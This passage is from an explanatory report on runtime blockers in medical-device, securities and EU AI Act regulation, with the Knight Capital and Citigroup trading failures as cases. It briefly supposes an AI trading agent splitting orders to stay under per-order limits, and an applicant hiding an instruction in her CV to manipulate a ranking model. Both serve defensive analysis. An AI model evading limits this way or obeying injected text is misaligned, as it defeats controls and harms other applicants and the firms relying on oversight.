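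The rules leave little room for updates without review. FDA's special controls require clinical data on the performance of the whole device, and proof that the maker has validated every control in the final design. Under the general US rules, a maker needs a new 510(k) clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes covers effects on clinical performance as well as new risks and altered risk controls, so the update above could need clearance even though no limit has changed. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) likewise advises makers to reassess any change that may affect the balance of benefit and risk.

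Tandem's record fits this reading. For a 2023 clearance of Control-IQ, it submitted a 13-week study of 34 adults who planned to use basal rates above 3 units an hour, according to Innolitics. The file for a 2025 clearance includes a clinical study with another insulin, Lyumjev. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows another clearance in April 2026. New doses and drugs would require evidence anyway, so these files do not isolate the effect of changing the algorithm. By contrast, when Tandem moved its Basal-IQ algorithm to a new type of pump platform in 2020, FDA accepted the earlier trial because the algorithm was identical. Tandem still had to test the modified pump software.

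Since the end of 2022, American law has allowed FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission each time. In its guidance for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A broader draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, covers the model's data, its performance in different patient groups and monitoring after sale. FDA's public clearance records now include a field for change plans.

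A fixed blocker could make such a plan easier to approve. The protocol might require every new version to keep the same cap and suspension rules, and to stay within set limits for time spent below 70 and above 180 mg/dL when tested on stored patient data. Those tests would have to cover underdosing, which the cap cannot prevent. But stored data record how patients responded to the old doses, so the maker would need a reliable simulation or a new trial to predict how they would respond to different ones.

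The EU has a similar threshold for review. For a class III device, the notified body must approve changes that could affect safety and performance, and the AI Act adds a separate test of substantial modification for high-risk AI. A maker can cite its unchanged blocker as evidence that an update is safe, but the notified body will want to know how the new algorithm affects patients when its doses stay within the limits.

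## Pre-trade controls in securities markets

Securities firms must by law run pre-trade controls, whereas makers of insulin pumps can choose how to limit the dose. These controls sit between a firm's trading systems and the exchange and block orders that fail their checks. The orders may come from a trading algorithm, a customer's computer or a human trader who mistypes a number. The checks must run before an order reaches the exchange, which can execute it within a fraction of a second.

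### What the American rule requires

In the United States, the duty comes from Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule for firms that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so through them. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a firm's controls must:

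- reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold;
- reject orders whose price or size is out of range, or that appear to be duplicates;
- stop orders in securities that the customer may not trade, and keep unauthorised people off the trading systems.

The rule sets no numerical thresholds. The firm chooses its own, which must be "appropriate", and the whole system must be "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The financial controls must stay under the firm's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer such as a hedge fund cannot raise its own credit limit. The firm may assign some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is a registered broker or dealer, but the firm remains responsible for them.

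At least once a year, the firm must review how well the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The firm must also keep a written description of the controls. The rule does not require an outside body to approve the blocker before the firm uses it.

### One order and its checks

Suppose a fund sends its broker an order to buy 5,000 shares at up to $40.10 each, while the stock trades at $40. The fund already holds $1,500,000 of shares through this broker and has another $250,000 of orders waiting. The broker's blocker might run these checks:

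| Check | Broker's limit | This order |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Stocks the fund may trade | On the list |
| Price | $38 to $42 (within 5 per cent of the market) | $40.10 |
| Size | 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares |
| Value | $500,000 | $200,500 |
| Total exposure | $2,000,000 | $1,950,500 |

The order to buy 5,000 shares passes. If the fund's software sent it again a moment later, total exposure would reach $2,151,000, so the blocker would reject the second copy. An order for 50,000 shares would fail the size check, and an order priced at $401 would fail the price check. But if the fund had meant to sell the 5,000 shares, the mistaken purchase would still pass every check.

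The exposure check works only if the broker counts unexecuted orders. If it counted only the shares the fund holds, each new order of this value would appear to raise exposure to $1,700,500. Ten such orders in different stocks could pass before any executed, bringing the fund's potential exposure to $3,755,000.

### The EU's more detailed list

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that use trading algorithms to include every order in their calculations of pre-trade limits as soon as they send it. It also lists the blockers they need: price limits, maximum order values and volumes, a cap on the number of messages, and a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee switches it back on.

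The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. This limits further damage but cannot reverse completed trades.

Sometimes a firm wants to send an order that its blocker has stopped, for example because a client intends to sell an unusually large holding. The regulation allows this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management function verifies the order and a designated person authorises it. Firms that give clients direct access to an exchange have a legal duty of complete mediation, which means they must pass every client order through their own controls, even if the client has controls too.

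Each year the risk management function writes a validation report, internal auditors check it and senior managers approve it. The firm must also test whether its systems and controls can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. An EU firm therefore has a clearer list of requirements than an American one, but both have to choose the limits themselves.

### Knight Capital, 2012

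Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once a parent order was filled, and did not retest the function.

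In late July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag activated Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept sending child orders for customer orders that had already been filled. Knight's staff then removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated Power Peg there as well.

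Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. It was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short, and it lost over $460 million.

Knight had blockers, but most of them checked orders before they reached the router, and the router created the errors. No control compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A price limit applied to the router's orders, but it did not cover orders that customers had sent before the market opened for the opening auction, and all 212 customer orders were of this type.

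The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order. If the positions built up evenly, the account passed its limit in about a second. Knight's main risk tool showed positions only after trades were made. It did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, so someone had to remember each limit and notice the breach. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

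Knight paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The law firm Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million in First Ever Market Access Rule* describes the case as the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The SEC dated the breach from 14 July 2011, the rule's initial compliance date, more than a year before the losses of August 2012.

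Knight's compliance staff had concluded that its controls satisfied the rule. They had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because it stated that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied.

### Citigroup's mistyped basket, 2022

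On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the bank's London unit, wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He or she typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the resulting basket of 349 orders through the firm's systems:

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value left |
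|---|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | None | None | $444bn |
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248bn | $196bn |
| Rejections for missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7bn | $189bn |
| Suspensions during execution | 242 | $163bn | $24.6bn |

An algorithm was selling the shares in small portions over the day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the basket about 14 minutes after entering it, but by then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. One European share index fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales. The firm lost $48 million.

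A trader cannot override a hard block. Citigroup's hard block applied to each stock separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. Even a basket of almost $700 billion could have passed if its 349 orders were each just under $2 billion. Citigroup had no hard block on the basket's total value in London, although its New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA found that such a limit would have stopped every order.

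The firm also used soft blocks, which are warnings that a trader can dismiss. The basket produced 711 warning messages in one pop-up window, which showed 18 lines at a time. The trader dismissed all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. The warning about the basket's total value gave no figure, because the system lacked the market data to calculate it. The same data failure had caused the entry screen to show a value of minus 58 million, which looked right for a sale, so it weakened both the trader's own check and the warning meant to back it up. A final window showed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK".

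Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far. The firm had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, fined it a further £33,880,000 (*Final Notice*, 2024). Both fines were reduced by 30 per cent because the firm settled. A week later the German regulator, BaFin, fined a sister company €12,975,000 for lacking effective trading limits and controls against erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024).

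An earlier loss at the London firm began when an exchange correctly blocked two orders. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a client wanted to move a large shareholding to Citigroup in May 2018. The firm planned to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, so the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both for exceeding its limit of €20 million per order. Staff split the purchase and resubmitted 2 million shares of it without a price limit, but did not notice that the sale had been rejected until after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The firm needed a fallback procedure that kept the two orders together.

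### How regulators judge a control

Only about 0.3 per cent of Citigroup's mistaken basket reached the market, but that was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. The regulators judged the controls against the risk, not by the share of the basket they had stopped. Having the required blocker does not show that it is in the right place or set at the right level.

Citigroup and Knight both had warnings about their controls before the failures that led to enforcement. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls, and the firm could have copied the basket limit from its own New York desk. The FCA faulted Citigroup for failing to review the 15 per cent threshold, not for raising it during the pandemic. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It then fixed that system without asking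 whether others could also send erroneous orders. A firm could still object, with some force, that any limit looks badly chosen after a loss, since regulators leave the numbers to firms and both cases followed very public failures.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority, gives firms more guidance in advance. It follows a 2024 review by national authorities, which found that most firms had pre-trade controls but that their practices varied and were not always robust. The briefing is not binding. It advises that:

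- a limit that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block, and traders should not be able to get round one by splitting an order;
- firms should apply value or volume limits to parent orders and child orders, and check that the child orders together do not exceed the parent;
- firms should test controls before use, after major changes to the algorithm that runs them, and after events that suggest a fault;
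- firms should record how often each control triggers and use the figures when they review its settings.

The check on the total of child orders would have addressed Knight's fault directly.

### AI agents

Rule 15c3-5 does not distinguish between orders from people and orders from software, so a broker has to check an AI agent's orders like any others. In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC, added a section on generative AI to its annual oversight report. According to *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), this was the first time the report had set out considerations for supervising, testing, monitoring and keeping records of agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Rhodes and Kang, who work for AlphaBitCore, match their own runtime gate for agents to FINRA's rules. The match is based on their reading of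 the rules, and they state that the gate does not replace supervision.

In the EU, ESMA considers trading algorithmic whenever a computer determines any part of an order beyond where to send it, even if a person approves the order. An agent that chooses a price or quantity would therefore need the full set of pre-trade controls. ESMA also expects firms to consider the risks of trading signals from generative AI and other advanced methods when they design those controls. It suggests retesting an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

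An agent could stay under a per-order limit by splitting orders, as with the shop's 199-euro refunds, so limits on totals probably matter more. ESMA notes that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act, although the list of such uses is reviewed annually.

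## What a blocker can show under the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements

Securities regulators tell firms which blockers to run, but the EU's AI Act works like product law. Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for whole AI systems whose use is "high-risk", and none of them prescribes a blocker. The provider (the company that develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name) has to work out what a blocker contributes to each requirement. The deployer (the organisation that uses the system) has separate duties.

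The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because standards and national authorities were not ready. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the amendment appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, to enter into force three days later. According to a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities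 must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### A blocker on rejection emails

The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Suppose a company sells a system that ranks the applications for a vacancy, passes the top 100 to a recruiter and drafts rejection emails to everyone else. A blocker between the model and the mail server holds each rejection email in a queue until a recruiter has opened the application and confirmed the decision.

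One vacancy attracts 500 women and 500 men who are equally well qualified. The ranking puts 70 men and 30 women on the shortlist of 100, and the blocker holds all 900 rejections, as designed. But the shortlist includes 14 per cent of the men and only 6 per cent of the women. An unbiased ranking would have shortlisted about 50 women, and rarely fewer than 40.

The blocker cannot prevent this harm, because an applicant ranked 800th loses her chance when the recruiter starts reading from the top, whether or not anyone emails her.

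The provider could check each shortlist before delivery and block any with too few women. With 1,000 applicants, such a rule would have caught this ranking. It works less well when there are few applicants. If ten women and ten men apply and the shortlist has four places, an unbiased ranking produces an all-male list about 4 per cent of the time. A rule against all-male lists would block those unbiased rankings and pass a biased one that included a single woman. The rule also assumes that the women and men are equally qualified, which the employer does not know in advance. If the fallback swapped candidates until the list balanced, the employer would be selecting people by sex, which discrimination law restricts. The check can flag a ranking for review, but a balanced list does not prove that the ranking is unbiased, since it may still have picked the wrong candidates of each sex.

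### Risk management, testing and data

Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The blocker deals with one hazard, the system rejecting someone without a human decision.

Testing can come close to proving that the blocker controls that hazard. The provider can submit 10,000 rejections with confirmations that are missing, forged or copied from another applicant. If none gets through, the provider can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the blocker lets through fewer than about three in 10,000 such attempts, as long as the test resembles real use. Article 9(8) requires providers to set metrics and probabilistic thresholds before they test, so the provider should choose its acceptable failure rate in advance. Article 9(6) also requires tests to ensure that the system performs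 consistently for its intended purpose, which here is finding suitable candidates. A count of blocked emails provides no evidence about that.

Article 9(2)(b) also requires the provider to consider foreseeable misuse. A provider can easily foresee that a busy recruiter will confirm 900 rejections at two seconds each, which takes half an hour, rather than at 30 seconds each, which takes seven and a half hours. The blocker could block bulk confirmations or impose a minimum reading time, but neither would ensure that the recruiter reads the applications.

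Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test a model. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for biases and take measures against them. The ranking in the example may favour men because the company trained it on the decisions of managers who did. The blocker acts after training and contributes nothing here unless it contains its own trained model, in which case the provider must account for that model's data too. Evidence for Article 10 has to come from analysing the data and from testing how the ranking's results differ between groups. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this work where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The 2026 amendment extends this exception to deployers.

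### Documentation, logs and instructions

Under Article 11, the provider must draw up technical documentation before launch and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. Evidence about a blocker fits under several headings:

- the architecture, including how software components feed into each other (point 2(c));
- the human oversight measures (point 2(e));
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible (point 2(g));
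- cybersecurity measures (point 2(h)).

The same annex requires information on potentially discriminatory impacts and on accuracy for specific groups of people, and the blocker's test reports contain neither. Under Article 25(4), a provider that buys the blocker from another firm needs a written agreement with that firm on information and technical access. Suppliers that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so a provider that chooses an open-source blocker may have to produce all the evidence itself.

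Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. A blocker is a convenient place to record them because every email passes through it. It can log the time, the application, the recruiter and the outcome. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The logs must also help to identify situations where the system may present a risk. The blocker in the example never receives the ranking, so an investigator could not work out from its log alone that women had a 6 per cent chance of making the shortlist, compared with 14 per cent for men. The provider has to log the ranking as well.

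Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer that cover the system's accuracy, known limitations and oversight measures. The provider should explain which mail routes the blocker covers, because an employer who connects a second mail service would bypass it. The instructions should also state that the blocker does not check the ranking. Otherwise an employer might take the absence of automatic rejections as a sign that the selection is fair. Although the blocker can give the reason for a block, it cannot help a recruiter understand why a candidate ranked 800th.

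### Human oversight and the power to stop

Under Article 14(4)(d), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The blocker strongly supports this for rejections, because it holds each one for a person to review.

Point (e) requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The blocker can carry out the stop by refusing every email once a recruiter presses the button. A blocker that acts only on its own rules does not satisfy point (e), because a person must be able to stop the system. To test the button, the provider could press it halfway through a batch and count the emails that still go out, including any that the mail server had already accepted. The provider also has to decide what counts as a safe state. Holding rejections for a day harms nobody, but if the button also holds invitations,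 some applicants may miss their interviews.

Point (b) concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. A queue of 900 prompts may make this bias worse, since recruiters can click through them as Citigroup's trader clicked through 711 warnings. The blocker's log would show 900 human decisions whether the recruiters considered each prompt or just clicked through. The provider could get better evidence by planting 20 strong applications among the 900 and counting how many the recruiters rescue.

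The oversight rule in Article 14(5) suits a blocker unusually well. It bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. A blocker could withhold the next step in the software until two different accounts have confirmed the match. This would prove that two accounts confirmed it, but not that two competent people checked it separately. The blocker also could not stop a guard who has seen the match on a screen from acting on it.

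### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. The blocker doesn't make the ranking more accurate.

A blocker is stronger evidence of robustness. Article 15(4) requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and adds that providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". This is the closest that Articles 9 to 15 come to describing a blocker. A provider can therefore cite a blocker as its solution but need not have one. The provider should also show what happens when the blocker crashes. The design is fail-safe if the emails stay in the queue, but not if the mail server sends them whenever it gets no response from the blocker.

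For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15(4) also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The blocker could create such a loop if the company retrains the ranking model on the recruiters' confirmations. Recruiters who confirm rejections without reviewing them will appear to agree with nearly every one, so retraining will reinforce the model's existing ranking.

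Article 15(5) covers attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction to rank her first in white text on her CV. The blocker would not catch this, because a ranking with her at the top looks like any other. If the hidden instruction were to reject all the other applicants at once, the blocker would hold the emails. The blocker limits a manipulated model to permitted actions, but in recruitment those can still cause harm.

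### A ban that depends on safeguards

The amendment gives blockers a more direct role outside the high-risk requirements. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to recital 12 of the amendment, the ban covers systems intended for that purpose, and also other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

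The recital's examples of safeguards include output controls, runtime prompt guardrails and filters, and refusal training. The European Parliament and Council consider safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Providers must allow for foreseeable attempts to get round the safeguards, and must correct misuse that they observe or others report.

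Under this ban, a blocker's measured performance can help determine whether a company may sell its product at all. The blocker is stronger evidence here than in recruitment because the harm is in a single image, which it can inspect before release, whereas bias in a ranking appears only when someone compares many applicants.

### Who examines the evidence

| AI system | Who assesses it | Requirements apply from |
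|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, including recruitment | The provider, through internal control | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other products in Section A of Annex I | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
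| AI in cars, aircraft and other products in Section B of Annex I | The sector's own authorities or assessors | Dates set by the sector's rules |

Internal control under Annex VI requires the recruitment system's provider to verify its quality management system, examine its technical documentation against the requirements, and check that its development process and post-launch monitoring match that documentation. No outsider has to test the blocker before employers start using it. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend assessment by notified bodies to recruitment and other Annex III uses.

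A notified body has much stronger powers under Annex VII. It can demand further tests of the blocker, run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, obtain access to the trained model. Providers of biometric systems can avoid assessment by a notified body only by applying harmonised standards, most of which were still in development in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

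Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly to the cars and aircraft in the bottom row, but the Commission has to take them into account when it writes new rules for those sectors. The amendment also moved the EU's machinery regulation into this group, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. For medical devices and other Section A products, the Commission can limit individual requirements where the product's own law already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones, so the maker of an insulin pump does not yet know exactly what it will have to show.

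In a recruitment case, a national equality body may examine the provider's documentation most closely. Article 77 gives authorities that protect fundamental rights access to it. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether discrimination occurred, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. The testers might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare their ranks, and the provider's evidence about its blocker would be irrelevant to that comparison.

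### Whether the blocker is itself high-risk

Only an AI system can be high-risk under Article 6. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The email blocker doesn't infer anything, because a programmer wrote its entire rule. A recital to the original Act excludes systems that carry out operations automatically using rules defined only by people. A conventional blocker is therefore outside the definition, but it still belongs in the recruitment system's documentation and tests because it is part of that system.

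A blocker that uses a trained classifier, for example to judge whether a rejection email gives an honest reason, does infer. A blocker is harder to classify if an engineer derives its rules from data with machine learning, then freezes them as readable code. It looks like conventional software, but its rules did not come from people alone, so a cautious provider would treat it as AI.

An AI-based blocker is high-risk if it is a "safety component" of certain products or infrastructure. Under Article 3(14) as amended, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. That describes most of the blockers in plants, cars and medical devices, and the results depend on where the blocker works:

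- An AI-based blocker on an insulin pump protects health, and the pump needs assessment by a notified body, so the blocker meets both conditions of Article 6(1).
- An AI-based blocker that stops dangerous valve commands in a gas supply network falls under point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure.
- An AI-based blocker on rejection emails protects applicants from unfair treatment, not from injury or damage to property, so it is not a safety component. It could still be high-risk under point 4 of Annex III if it helps to filter or evaluate applicants.

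The amendment narrowed the definition. Under Recital 7, the provider determines the system's intended purpose, and Article 6(1a) excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety. A provider can't rely on this exclusion by calling its blocker a quality-control tool if the blocker's failure endangers people or property. Article 3(14) also covers any component that meets that test, and Article 6(1b) applies the same test to AI systems that the exclusion would otherwise cover.

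Whether a blocker's failure endangers anyone is debatable, since the guarded system may behave well without it. The provider's own risk analysis probably settles the question, because a provider that relies on its blocker to make a risk acceptable can hardly argue that losing the blocker would be harmless.

These rules give companies a reason to prefer conventional code. Adding an AI-based blocker to a medical device could make a previously unaffected product subject to the high-risk requirements, whereas adding a fixed dose limit would not. However, an AI-based blocker might recognise dangers that nobody can write down as a rule.

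The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and does not appear to have issued a final version. Article 6(5) had required the guidelines by 2 February 2026. According to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the draft also covers the definition of an AI system, human involvement and agentic systems. It predates the signing of the amendment, so the Commission may have to revise the draft's treatment of safety components. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as Addleshaw Goddard points out in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high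 risk AI systems*.

### Changes behind a fixed boundary

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after launch that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Anyone who makes such a change legally becomes the provider. If an employer switches off the email blocker, the system probably no longer meets Article 14, so the employer may take on all the provider's obligations.

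Suppose the company retrains its ranking model every month but doesn't change the blocker. It could argue that no retraining is a substantial modification, because whatever the model has learned, the blocker still limits the system to the actions the assessment covered, which are ranking applications, sending invitations and holding rejections until a person confirms them.

The argument is sound where the assessment accepted everything inside the boundary. If a drone may safely fly anywhere within its geofence, a new autopilot that chooses different routes there does not make the drone more likely to cross the geofence, provided the blocker can handle having to intervene more often. Likewise, retraining the recruitment model cannot cause an unconfirmed rejection.

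It fails where the assessment relied on the system usually choosing well among the permitted actions. If p(a) is the probability that the system takes action a, and h(a) is the harm that results, the expected harm is:

expected harm = Σ p(a) × h(a), summed over all permitted actions

The blocker determines which actions are in the sum, and so limits the worst single outcome, but retraining can still change the probabilities of those actions. The blocker allows every possible ranking of the 1,000 applicants, including one with all the women at the bottom. If the version the company assessed gave women and men an equal 10 per cent chance of making the shortlist, and retraining reduced the women's chance to 6 per cent, the system would have begun to discriminate without a single blocked action. The change would affect compliance, so it would be a substantial modification unless the company had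 planned for it.

The Act offers a safer way to allow regular retraining. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to include the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. As in the FDA's change plans for medical devices, the company could commit to keeping the blocker unchanged and testing each new version on stored applications. A version would go live only if its accuracy and its selection rates for women and men stayed within stated limits.

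Performance can also drift when nobody changes the system. For example, applicants may start writing their CVs with AI, so that features the model relied on no longer distinguish good candidates. This is probably not a substantial modification, because the definition refers to a change to the AI system, so the provider would not need a new assessment. The provider would still have to act, because Article 15(1) requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, Article 9 requires the provider to evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring after launch, and Article 20 requires immediate correction if the system no longer complies.

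Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial. A provider with a certificate from a notified body under Annex VII must report any planned change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether a new assessment is needed. The notified body may well give less weight than the provider does to the fact that the blocker is unchanged.

### Compliant systems that still present a risk

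Even a provider that meets every requirement may have to change its system. Article 82 applies when a market surveillance authority evaluates a high-risk system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must first consult the national body responsible for fundamental rights. It must require the provider to remove the risk without undue delay, and can set a deadline. The provider has to correct every affected system it has sold in the EU, and the Commission reviews whether the national measure was justified.

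Suppose the recruitment company has corrected its model, and its tests show no difference in how the model treats equally qualified women and men. Its blocker has never let an unconfirmed rejection through. An authority then finds that recruiters at dozens of employers confirm the whole queue within minutes, and that applicants with long career breaks almost never reach an interview. The authority could accept the company's entire file and still order a change, such as showing recruiters the suitable applicants in random order.

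## The European standards for the AI Act and the presumption they give

By December 2026 the European Commission had cited one harmonised standard under the AI Act. It covers a provider's business procedures; the behaviour of the AI system is left to later standards. At least for now, a provider that relies on a blocker therefore has to argue that the blocker helps meet the Act's requirements, without a presumption of conformity.

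### From request to citation

The European Commission starts the process by asking the European standards bodies for standards to support particular legal requirements. It sent its first request on AI to two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023, before the EU had adopted the Act, and updated it in June 2025. The Commission lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management, logging, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

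JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Commission officials attend as observers and explain what the Act requires, but they don't vote or draft.

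A finished draft, marked "prEN", goes to public enquiry, where anyone in a member country can comment. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote afterwards. In October 2025, with the work badly late, CEN and CENELEC agreed on a faster procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes it. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The AI standards can also skip the formal vote if the enquiry result is positive, and JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. A maker who designs a blocker to a first edition can therefore expect the text to change.

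Publication as an "EN" standard has no legal effect by itself. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the Act, first assesses the text. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that requirements must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that tests must be reproducible so that they demonstrate compliance objectively. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, and the presumption begins. If a member state or the European Parliament later objects, the Commission can keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

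An annex to each standard shows which requirements the presumption covers by mapping the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. Suppose a future standard on human oversight has a clause on stop buttons, which the annex maps to Article 14(4)(e), but nothing on automation bias, the subject of point (b). If the recruitment company from the earlier example builds its button as the clause prescribes, an authority that doubts the button has to show that it fails to meet point (e). But if the authority asks whether recruiters confirm rejections without reading them, the company has no presumption and must produce its own evidence.

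### EN 18286 on quality management

The cited standard is EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it sets requirements for a quality management system at organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

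EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have written procedures for matters such as design control, testing, data management and incident reporting. A provider that follows the standard can gain a presumption that its procedures meet Article 17. For example, a recruitment company's procedure might call for 10,000 simulated rejections before each release, to test a blocker that should stop any rejection a recruiter hasn't confirmed. If 40 of them go out without confirmation, the company has followed its procedure correctly, but the test has shown that the blocker does not work.

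Article 17 also requires the provider to record how it will meet any requirement that harmonised standards do not cover. Until the Commission cites more of these standards, the provider must address nearly everything about the blocker's design and performance in that record.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, gives a provider no presumption of conformity, because the European Commission found that the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ too much from the Act's. ETUC reports that CEN and CENELEC nevertheless put ISO/IEC 42001 to enquiry for adoption as a European standard. An "EN" in front of a standard's number therefore doesn't show that the standard gives the presumption, and a buyer would still need to check the Official Journal.

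### The drafts that matter for a blocker

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and then aimed for the end of 2026. In October 2026, European Parliament Research described every standard except EN 18286 as still under development. Luxembourg's standards portal gives a fuller list in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), dated July. The drafts bear on a blocker in different ways:

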